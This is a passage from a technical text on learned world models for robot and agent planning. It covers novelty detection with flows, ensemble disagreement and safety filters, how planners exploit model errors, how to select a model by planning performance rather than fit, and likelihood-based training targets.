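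Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC, with photographs as the familiar data, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 1.000 and faces with 0.997, but they could not explain why it worked so well. In a test with Gaussian data, WAIC was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall, so it should miss inputs that are anomalous because their density is too high. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the performance reported for WAIC, so using it as the only safeguard is risky.

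### Likelihood with intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues flag an input as unfamiliar if either its likelihood or its local intrinsic dimension is low. The second condition catches inputs like the grey frame, which have a high density but few ways to vary. To estimate the dimension for a flow, they take the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image and count the singular values above a cutoff, which they set using only training data. For small colour images the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so this takes much more computation than the likelihood alone.

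The method works with a single trained flow or diffusion model and needs no outside data. With a flow, it raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers against photographs and kept plain likelihood's 0.987 in the opposite direction. It did less well at telling faces from photographs, with an AUROC of 0.655.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves. An engineer without examples of the anomalies would not know which pair that is.

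### Similarity-scaled noise

The pure-noise experiment described earlier is a variant of a method that Kim and Yoon call Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). SPEM also uses $\lambda$, the input image's similarity to the closest training image, but it adds noise to the input image instead of replacing the image with noise. The noise has standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.4$, and the flow then scores the noisy image.

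The similarity comes from ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, so SPEM relies on a large set of labelled images that the other tests do not use. Kim and Yoon compared most of the methods on the same flow. The table gives the AUROC, with the familiar data named first.

| Score | Photographs, house numbers | Photographs, faces | Faces, photographs | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
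| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Compressed-size correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM far outperforms the other likelihood methods, but, as with pure noise, similarity alone does as well or better, and Kim and Yoon do not claim otherwise. To test whether the flow could help when similarity is less reliable, they replaced $\lambda$ with random values that separated familiar from anomalous images with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But the familiar images in that test were house numbers, for which plain likelihood already scores above 0.99, so adding the random values made detection worse.

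### Uncertainty about the model and randomness in the world

The tests so far apply to an observation after it arrives. Planning also requires estimating how reliable a prediction is for an action the agent has not taken. Model-based agents often do this with an ensemble of dynamics models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The agent measures how much the models' predictions differ.

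Disagreement separates two kinds of uncertainty. Randomness in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data the agent collects. Uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. A standard measure of the second kind is

$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ for action $a$ in state $s$. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average randomness that the models predict.

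If every model has learned that the door opens on three pushes out of four, both terms are 0.811 bits and $u$ is zero. The outcome is uncertain, but more data would not make it more predictable. If the agent meets a new kind of door, one model might give it a 95% chance of opening and another 5%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.286 bits. The disagreement $u$ is then 0.714 bits, so the agent should be careful.

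A planner can subtract a multiple of the disagreement $u$ from the predicted reward at each step. If one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and a total disagreement of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and a total disagreement of 0.5, a penalty of one point per unit of disagreement gives the first plan a score of 6 and the second 7.5, so the planner prefers the second. This discourages plans that look good only because the model is wrong. But if the penalty is too large, the agent won't do anything new.

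Other penalties use a separate novelty detector. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder to keep planned trajectories close to the training data. In simulated robot tasks, the planner made better use of limited data than earlier methods.

### Disagreement compared with likelihood

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compared ensemble disagreement with the density of a normalizing flow. Their safety filter overrides a robot's action if the world model predicts a failure or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. The filter also looks ahead, so it can steer the robot away from unfamiliar states before the robot reaches them.

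They first simulated a car whose training data never included the unsafe region. Using disagreement, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states. Using the flow's density of the state and action together, it classified 87% correctly, and using the density of the predicted state alone, only 56%. A wrong prediction can make the predicted state look familiar. In one example, a car entered an unknown region, and the world model predicted that it would jump back to a familiar, safe place.

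In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Predicted failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Predicted failures and flow density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Predicted failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
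| Predicted failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter based on total uncertainty had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the robot from finishing because ordinary randomness could trigger it. The filter based on disagreement had slightly more failures but many more successes.

To set the threshold, Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction, which calibrates a detector on held-out familiar data. They computed a high quantile of the disagreement within each held-out trajectory, then chose a threshold that most of these values fall below. With 99 trajectories and a 5% error rate, the threshold would be the 95th smallest value. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of having most of its steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many anomalies the test will catch.

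The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual disturbance, such as a failed camera, occurs. The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, so low disagreement does not prove that a prediction is right.

### When disagreement fades during a rollout

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more specific problem in the type of latent world model that Dreamer uses. They trained such models on four simulated control tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors to measure disagreement. They ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared them with the simulator's output for the same actions.

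The error grew throughout the rollouts, but the disagreement between the predictors did not. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high, partly because Berger and colleagues had chosen those states for their high disagreement, then quickly fell to the level of familiar states. The rollouts seemed to drift towards well-known regions of the latent space, where the predictors agree, even though the real system was somewhere else. The models also overestimated rewards, perhaps because those regions corresponded to successful behaviour.

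An agent should therefore treat an early peak in disagreement as a reason to reject a whole long rollout, and should not judge the rollout by the disagreement at its end. A rollout from a familiar state may have no such peak, so the agent also needs to keep rollouts short and update the latent state with real observations. In Berger and colleagues' tests, one-step predictions with regular updates stayed accurate from familiar states, while errors from unfamiliar states started large but shrank.

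### Monitoring real robots

After acting, an agent can compare its prediction with the outcome. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) does this with DreamerV3. The method averages the absolute prediction error over several steps, tracks the error in predicted reward, and raises an alarm if either exceeds a threshold. This test could catch a screen that freezes while the agent moves, but only after the fact, and an unlucky random outcome can also set it off.

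Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared several scores for detecting failures in a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. Their world model learned only from successful runs. The spread of its predictions classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for a flow's likelihood and 87.9% for prediction error. With only 16 test runs, these differences are too small to show which score is best. All three did much better than an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which classified 61.0% correctly.

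The spread of one model's predictions formally estimates randomness, not uncertainty about the model. It can still rise on unfamiliar inputs, but training doesn't guarantee this. In the simulated car test, a similar measure did worse than disagreement. Ward and colleagues' world model uses features from a pretrained video encoder, so part of its accuracy may come from the encoder.

Sensor quality also affects how well a monitor detects anomalies. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tested a world-model monitor on 240 runs of a real robotic crane. Its average precision, which is higher when true anomalies are ranked above normal runs, was 93% with low-noise measurements and 77% with a camera alone.

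### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what might go wrong and when the agent needs to know:

- **A dead or frozen sensor.** Check directly for frames with almost no variation, or for identical frames while the agent is moving. The compressed-size correction also catches blank frames.
- **A lasting change of environment.** Use a typicality test if the agent can wait for a batch of well-separated observations.
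- **Unfamiliar objects or scenes.** Try similarity to the training images first, if a pretrained encoder suits the camera. Without one, the dual threshold on likelihood and intrinsic dimension has the best record across both easy and hard pairs.
- **An untried action.** Use ensemble disagreement about the state and action together, then compare the prediction with the outcome once the agent has acted.

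Plain likelihood may be enough when the input is a few simple measurements, such as joint angles. In every case, the threshold should reflect how often the test runs. At 30 frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame means about 18 false alarms a minute, which is a good reason to calibrate on whole trajectories. Engineers should also try the test on anomalies that are simpler than the training data and on ones that are more complicated, because several of these methods work well on one kind and fail on the other.

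## Choosing a learned world model for planning

Engineers choosing among several trained world models usually plan with the one that fits held-out data best, but that model can lead to worse actions than another would. A perfect model would have the best fit and also give the best plans. Real models all have errors, though, and a planner depends on some predictions far more than on others. The model with the best overall fit can therefore be less accurate on the predictions that most affect the plan.

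### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximize likelihood, and the planner then chooses actions to maximize predicted reward:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log q_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

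The reward $r$ does not appear in the first expression, so training gives no extra weight to accuracy where the reward depends on it.

Lambert and colleagues measured the mismatch on two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and in half cheetah, a two-legged robot has to run. Their planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences close to them, and repeats. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, and averaged the reward from planning with each model over ten trials. The table shows how strongly that reward correlated with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data.

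| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected while the agent was learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. In cartpole, likelihood was informative about reward when measured on states that a good controller visits, but not on states drawn from across the state space. Half cheetah does not follow this pattern, so no single kind of test data makes likelihood reliable. According to the project page, *mbrl mismatch*, scoring whole trajectories instead of random batches raised the cartpole correlation slightly.

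The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. On cartpole data from the whole state space, the reward peaked well before the validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data, so choosing the version with the lowest loss would have given a model that earned less reward than an earlier one.

In a last experiment, Lambert and colleagues deliberately damaged a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its final layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and they heavily penalized any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly, so anyone choosing by likelihood would have picked the damaged model. The experiment proves that such models exist close to good ones, but ordinary training does not search for them, so the result is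 weak evidence of how often they arise.

There is a theoretical link between fit and reward, but it is weak. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training methods that address the problem, give a standard bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average KL divergence from the true environment on the training data, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. If the agent behaves exactly as it did when it collected the data, the return that the model predicts differs from the true return by at most

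$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 1 would require a divergence below about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats per transition, and no realistic model of a complex environment comes close. The full bound also has a second term, which grows as the agent's behaviour departs from that in the data. Fitting the data better does not reduce this term, and a planner has to depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it.

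### Errors on the variables that decide the task

Some errors do no harm because they concern things the agent doesn't need to know. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolates this effect in an 8 by 8 grid where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a bit that flips at every step, and the positions of two moving objects.

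Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true rules of the grid, with separate amounts of noise on the relevant and irrelevant variables. They also trained seven neural networks. They scored each model by its decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE),

$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

where $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the predicted value of variable $j$ after $t$ steps of a rollout, $s_{t,j}$ is the true value, and $H$ is 10. The weights $w_j$ sum to one and are zero for irrelevant variables. Equal weights on all 12 variables give the ordinary total error instead.

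Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with task success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. Two of the noisy models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on irrelevant variables succeeded 97% of the time, as often as an exact model, while the one with most of its noise on relevant variables succeeded 37% of the time.

Which variables matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and one with noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In a new task, the colour determined which of two goals was a hazard. The model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, while the other stayed at 97%, although the model with noise on the colour had the lower total error.

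Engineers should expect less clear results in practice. Wang and colleagues knew which variables were relevant because they had designed the grid, and their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed. Their planner also read only the relevant variables, so errors in the others could not affect it. The strong correlation comes mainly from the 48 noisy models, for which it was −0.98. Among the seven neural networks, both error measures correlated with success at +0.43, so larger errors went with slightly better planning. Seven models are too few to establish that this effect is real, but the result does show that DRPE is not yet a dependable way to rank learned models.

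### Rare events that averages hide

An average over the right variables can still mislead, as one of the neural networks in this study shows. Wang and colleagues trained it on 12,000 random transitions, which included very few key pickups. When the agent picked up the key, the variable for carrying it should have changed to 1, but the model predicted 0.19. The planner treats any value below 0.5 as "not carrying", so it predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail. The agent wandered on its own side of the wall and never reached the goal, although the model's total error was similar to that of noisy models with 97% success.

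The squared error at a pickup was 0.67, which is very large for a variable between 0 and 1. But if pickups make up one transition in 1,000, the mistake adds only about 0.00006 to the one-step error averaged over all transitions and all 12 variables. A slightly better prediction of the moving objects could easily offset it. Likelihood gives rare transitions as little weight. Authored world models have a similar problem, since a program can pass all its tests on recorded transitions and still lose games.

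Evaluating a model only on the relevant variables can also hide problems in its rollouts. Wang and colleagues trained a network that ignored the irrelevant variables altogether. It had the lowest DRPE of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data.

### Errors that change the ranking of actions

A planner compares candidate plans, so an error that affects all of them equally may not change its choice. Suppose the goal is at position 10, and two plans would end at positions 4 and 6. Model A predicts 1 and 3, so the planner correctly picks the second plan, even though the model's mean squared error is 9. Model B predicts 5.5 and 4.5, which reduces the error to 2.25 but leads the planner to pick the first plan, which ends farther from the goal.

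For any set of $K$ candidate plans from the same starting state, the mean squared error splits exactly into a shared part and a part that differs between plans. If $e_k$ is the error in the predicted outcome of plan $k$, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of these errors, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert e_k \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{e} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert e_k - \bar{e} \rVert^2.$$

Model A makes the same error on both outcomes, while model B's error is entirely in the difference between them. A shared error can still make the planner choose the wrong plan if it is large compared with the distance to the goal. For example, a model that placed both outcomes 6 units too far along would predict 10 and 12, and the planner would pick the first plan when the second is better.

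*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the shared error and the relative error in four families of latent world models on four simulated tasks. Min and colleagues ran 300 candidate plans from each of 256 starting states per task to obtain the true outcomes. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, removing only the relative error gave a better ranking of plans and better top candidates than removing only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

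So the part of the error that contributes most to a fit score may not be the part most worth fixing. This does not always hold, since removing the shared error worked better on two tasks in a separate test of another model. The correction also requires knowing the true outcomes, so it is only useful as a diagnostic.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested whether ordinary training gains lead to better choices of plan. They took six pairs of existing model and task and continued training each with three methods, for 18 configurations in total. To compare models fairly, they fixed a set of 128 candidate plans for each starting state and ran every plan in the simulator. Prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, but the quality of the selected plans improved significantly in only seven. On Cube, where a robot arm has to move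 a cube, one method cut the error by 23% and changed 80% of the planner's choices, but 13% of choices improved, 16% got worse and the rest made no difference.

A better guide was how well the candidates' predicted costs matched their true costs, where a plan's cost is its final distance from the goal in the latent space. Multiplying all the predicted costs by a positive number, or adding a constant, does not change which plan looks best, so Lu and colleagues measured only the error that remains after the best such adjustment. They call this the decision-relevant residual. If $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true costs across the candidates, the normalized residual is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ when $\rho$ is positive and 1 otherwise. Across the 18 configurations, a fall in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with better selection, compared with 0.61 for a fall in prediction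 error.

### Errors that grow with planning depth

A planner that looks further ahead needs longer rollouts, so errors have more time to build up. When Wang and colleagues increased the planner's depth from one step to four in the grid, noise on relevant variables did more damage. Noise on irrelevant variables was harmless at every depth.

Because the grid planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, an error can be harmless at one planning depth and serious at another. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 cells. After one step, a coordinate rounds to the wrong cell about 1% of the time. After four steps, the standard deviation is 0.4 cells and the coordinate is wrong about 21% of the time. One-step error is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to determine which depth is safe.

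*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) gives a more striking example, from an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a latent world model published earlier in 2026. Singh compared three trained versions on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The original developers released one version, and Singh trained the other two. The table gives each version's one-step error as a multiple of the error from predicting that nothing moves. Near goals were 25 frames ahead in a recording, and far goals were 100.

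| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached, 50 steps allowed | Far goals reached, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, the versions that predicted better also planned better, but for far goals the least accurate version planned best by far. With 50 steps allowed, it ended an average of 40.5 units from the goal, while the two more accurate versions ended 122.5 and 116.6 units away, farther than the 111.1 units for random actions. The more accurate versions still reached the goal more often than random actions did, but when they missed, they often overshot badly.

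This does not show that accuracy itself caused the failures. The two accurate versions predict from the last three frames, while the least accurate one uses a single frame, so context length could explain the result equally well. The early version also differed in its learning rate, regularization weight and method of encoding actions. Singh tested each version on 50 episodes and trained only one copy of each of his own. Even so, an engineer choosing among these three versions by one-step error would have picked a poor planner for far goals.

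A rollout can also be too short. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested latent models on simulated robot-arm tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. With five-step rollouts, the models ranked the expert's next actions above at least 90% of random alternatives only for targets up to five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved their validation loss but did not extend this range.

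Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. At twenty steps, the learned model did almost as well, at 40%. Improving the model's fit can't solve this problem, because the planner scored each plan by how close it came to the target, and a good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to position the gripper.

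Longer rollouts helped despite their accumulated errors. When the planner aimed at an image of the finished task and replanned after every step, extending the rollouts from five steps to thirty raised the success rate from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation. Giving the five-step planner intermediate targets from an expert raised its success rate to 76%, but an agent on a new task would have no such expert. The best rollout length therefore depends on the model's errors and the distance to the goal, and an engineer has to find it by testing.

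### How planners exploit model errors

A held-out test measures a model's errors on recorded actions. The planner, however, selects actions whose predicted outcomes look good, and a predicted outcome can look good either because the plan works or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the model correctly judges 999 of every 1,000 failing plans but rates the other one above a plan that works. Its average accuracy is high, but a search that tries 100 failing plans has about a 10% chance of finding one that the model overrates, and a search that tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Searching more plans can therefore make the final plan worse.

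*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this in DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from images. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door. CEM tried 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, and Tian and colleagues executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success was 28%.

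They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common but not inevitable.

The model's own predictions hardly helped identify the bad plans. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones with an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Novelty scores on the predicted states did little better, because most of the bad plans ended in predicted states that looked realistic. Restricting actions to the range of the training data prevented some failures, but other bad plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

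Part of the cause on Wall was that some recorded positions in the data did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%. A held-out set with the same faulty positions would not have revealed the problem. Tian and colleagues also improved the planner without changing the model. They trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%.

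More search can also help. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) distinguishes failures where the planner never tries the right action from failures where the model ranks a wrong action first. When the model's errors are small, the planner fails because it hasn't tried the right action, so a larger search is useful. When the errors are large, a larger search mainly finds more actions that the model scores too highly. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that two released models gave informative but unreliable scores, yet a wider search still raised success. Replanning from new observations raised it further, from 77.1% to 91.0% on a maze task, because the agent could correct a bad plan before completing it.

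Engineers can measure how much a planner exploits a model's errors by comparing the return the model predicts for the chosen plan with the return the agent receives. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) made this comparison because planners that follow the model's gradients might exploit its errors more than planners that sample. With the shortest rollouts, the predicted return was about 2 too high for every planner, and the study found no evidence that its combined gradient and sampling method was worse than sampling alone. A gap shared by all planners suggests that the model is optimistic in general, while a gap that grows with more search would suggest exploitation.

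### Why latent losses are not comparable

Many of these models predict the latent code of the next image rather than the image itself, and their loss is the squared error in that code. The errors of two models with different encoders are therefore in different units.

Suppose two models encode images identically, except that one model's numbers are ten times smaller. Its squared error is 100 times lower, but the planner makes the same choices because all distances have shrunk by the same factor. An encoder that gave every image the same code would have no prediction error at all, but planning would be impossible because the codes would not distinguish one state from another. Min and colleagues report a real example from LeWorldModel, whose training includes a term that keeps the codes spread out. Without that term, the prediction loss fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell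 on every task.

Singh divides a model's error by the error of a model that predicts no change, which removes the difference in units. This ratio does not show what an encoder leaves out. In the grid, a code that recorded the agent's position but not the key could have a very low ratio and still be useless for the task.

Singh also found that the measured validation loss can be wrong for a single model. A normalization layer used outdated statistics during evaluation, so one version of the model had a validation loss of 4.60, compared with 0.015 on the same data when the loss was computed as it is during training. Choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss would have selected for up-to-date statistics rather than for the best model. Recomputing the statistics fixed the problem without changing the model's weights.

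If the models can assign likelihoods to the original observations, engineers can compare those instead. Otherwise, they can give each model the same candidate plans, run the plans in a simulator, and check how well the model's ranking matches a physical measure such as the final distance between an object and its target. As a control, Min and colleagues also encoded the real outcomes and ranked the plans by those codes. For LeWorldModel on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, this raised the rank correlation with the physical result from 0.193 to 0.631, so prediction errors caused much of the problem. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero for all five model families even with the real outcomes. Better prediction could not have helped there, because the distance between codes was almost unrelated to the cube's position.

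### Where better fit did improve planning

Fit still separates useful models from useless ones. In one comparison by Alrasheed and colleagues, a planner with nearby targets but an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. In Singh's test, the most accurate version reached more of the near goals than any other version, though the differences could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues cut DINO-WM's prediction error on PushT by 17% to 25%, which closed 45% to 57% of the gap between choices based on the model's predictions and choices based on true outcomes.

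Accuracy helps most directly in the situations that the planner creates. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that exploited LeWorldModel's false prediction that a robot arm would pick up a cube it had missed. The remedy was to run the planner, collect its failures, fine-tune the model on them, and retrain the planner. On the harder version of the test, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM, another latent model.

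Most of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks, and several comparisons involve only a few trained models. It shows that the model with the best fit may not produce the best plans, but it is too limited to estimate how often this happens with large models on real robots. It therefore makes sense to use fit to discard weak candidates and more direct tests of planning to choose among the rest.

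### A procedure for choosing a model

Tests that take the least time and compute should come first, so that fewer models need the longer ones. The first step is to list the variables and events that the task depends on and report the error on each separately. Events such as picking up a key need their own test cases, because a model can get them wrong and still have a low average error on the relevant variable. If a model predicts only latent codes, a small network can often read physical quantities such as positions from them. This stage should eliminate models that get an essential event wrong, but small differences in average error are not a good reason to reject a model.

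The next step is to test each remaining model on rollouts as long as those the planner will use. The test should include several different plans from the same starting state, to check whether the model ranks them correctly, and should use the kind of actions the planner can produce. Singh's planner held each action for five frames, whereas the recorded actions varied from frame to frame. The corrected model's relative one-step error was 0.068 with the recorded actions and 0.116 with the held ones, so a test on recorded actions alone would have understated the model's error on the planner's actions.

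In the third stage, the engineer lets the planner search with each model, executes the plans it chooses, and compares the predicted outcomes with the real ones. Each model needs its own test because the planner will find different errors in each. A shared set of plans still helps compare how models rank the same options, but it may not contain the plans that exploit a particular model's errors. Tian and colleagues suggest running the planner on about 50 problems and executing its plan after every round of the search. If plans from later rounds fail on problems that earlier ones solved, the engineer can shorten the search, penalize suspicious plans, or train the model on the failures and test it again.

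The engineer should base the final choice on return in the real task, or in the best available simulator if real trials are dangerous. Every model should face the same starting states and have the same planning budget. Singh's 50 episodes were too few to establish a difference between success rates of 84% and 94%. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size requires about 150 independent episodes per model. The engineer should repeat the comparison if the task, the distance to the goal or the planner changes, since any of these can change which model is best.

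## Training targets for learned world models

Likelihood training trains a model to be accurate about everything in the data, including details no planner will use. A designer who knows what the model is for can choose a narrower target. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a world model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. But the purpose can change after training, and the model can't recover information that its training target let it discard.

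### Likelihood and reconstruction

A Dreamer-type agent can't compute the likelihood of an image directly, because that would mean summing over every latent state that could have produced it. It trains instead on the kind of bound described earlier, which comes from an exact identity. Let $h_t$ be the network's memory of earlier steps and actions, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ its prediction of the latent state before the image $o_t$ arrives, and $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ the encoder's estimate afterwards. For one step,

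$$\log p(o_t \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(o_t \mid z_t, h_t)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\big).$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction and accurate prediction of the latent state. The third measures how far the encoder's estimate is from the exact posterior. It is intractable but never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *K-PWM* (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for whole sequences and notes that the bound equals the log-likelihood when the encoder's estimate matches the exact posterior.

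The latent state must be enough to reconstruct the whole observation, so it tends to keep information that a later task might need. But each part of the observation matters in training only as much as it affects the score, and a small object affects the score very little.

Suppose an agent must catch a ball in a game whose frames are 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values. The ball covers 2 by 2 pixels, or 12 values, and each differs from the patterned wall behind it by 100 of the 256 brightness levels. A model that leaves out the ball adds $12 \times 100^2 = 120{,}000$ to its squared error. If it uses the spare capacity to cut its typical error on the wall from 5 levels to 3, its squared error falls by $12{,}276 \times (25 - 9)$, or about 196,000. The model without the ball therefore scores better, even though the agent can't use it to catch the ball.

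Uncertainty about the ball's position adds to the problem. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, the best prediction under squared error is a faint image of the ball in each place, only 10 levels different from the wall. A model with enough capacity and data would learn the wall perfectly and still represent the ball, so the omission results from the model's limits as well as from likelihood.

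### Weighting the likelihood

One remedy keeps the likelihood but gives some transitions more weight:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[w(s,a,s') \log q(s' \mid s,a)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded data. Wei and colleagues describe several such methods, which mostly choose the weights to suit the agent's current policy, the rule by which it selects actions. Policy-adapted Dynamics Model Learning addresses the finding that a model trained on all of an agent's past data makes larger errors on the most recent data. It gives less weight to transitions collected by policies unlike the current one. Another method, GAMPS, gives more weight to transitions that have a large effect on the direction in which the policy should improve.

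If the weight depends only on the state and action, the true distribution is still the best prediction, and the weights just determine where a limited model is most accurate. If the weight also depends on the outcome, the best prediction for a given state and action is instead proportional to $p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s,a,s')$. Suppose the weight is the agent's return, which is 10 if the sticking door opens and 1 if it stays shut. The door opens 75% of the time, but the weighted model gives it a probability of $7.5/7.75$, or 97%. Discriminator Augmented MBRL weights by return, but corrects for the difference between the model and the world when it trains the policy. Wei and colleagues report that this correction was crucial to its performance.

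Weighting whole transitions doesn't help with the ball, because the ball covers only 12 of the 12,288 values in every frame, no matter how much weight the frame gets. The weights also go out of date as the policy changes.

### Value equivalence

Another approach is to train on the quantities that a planner computes with the model. A value function $v$ estimates the total future reward from each state, usually with later rewards discounted. Many planning methods improve this estimate with the Bellman update,

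$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\right],$$

which adds the next reward to the discounted value of the state that follows under the policy $\pi$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The corresponding loss is

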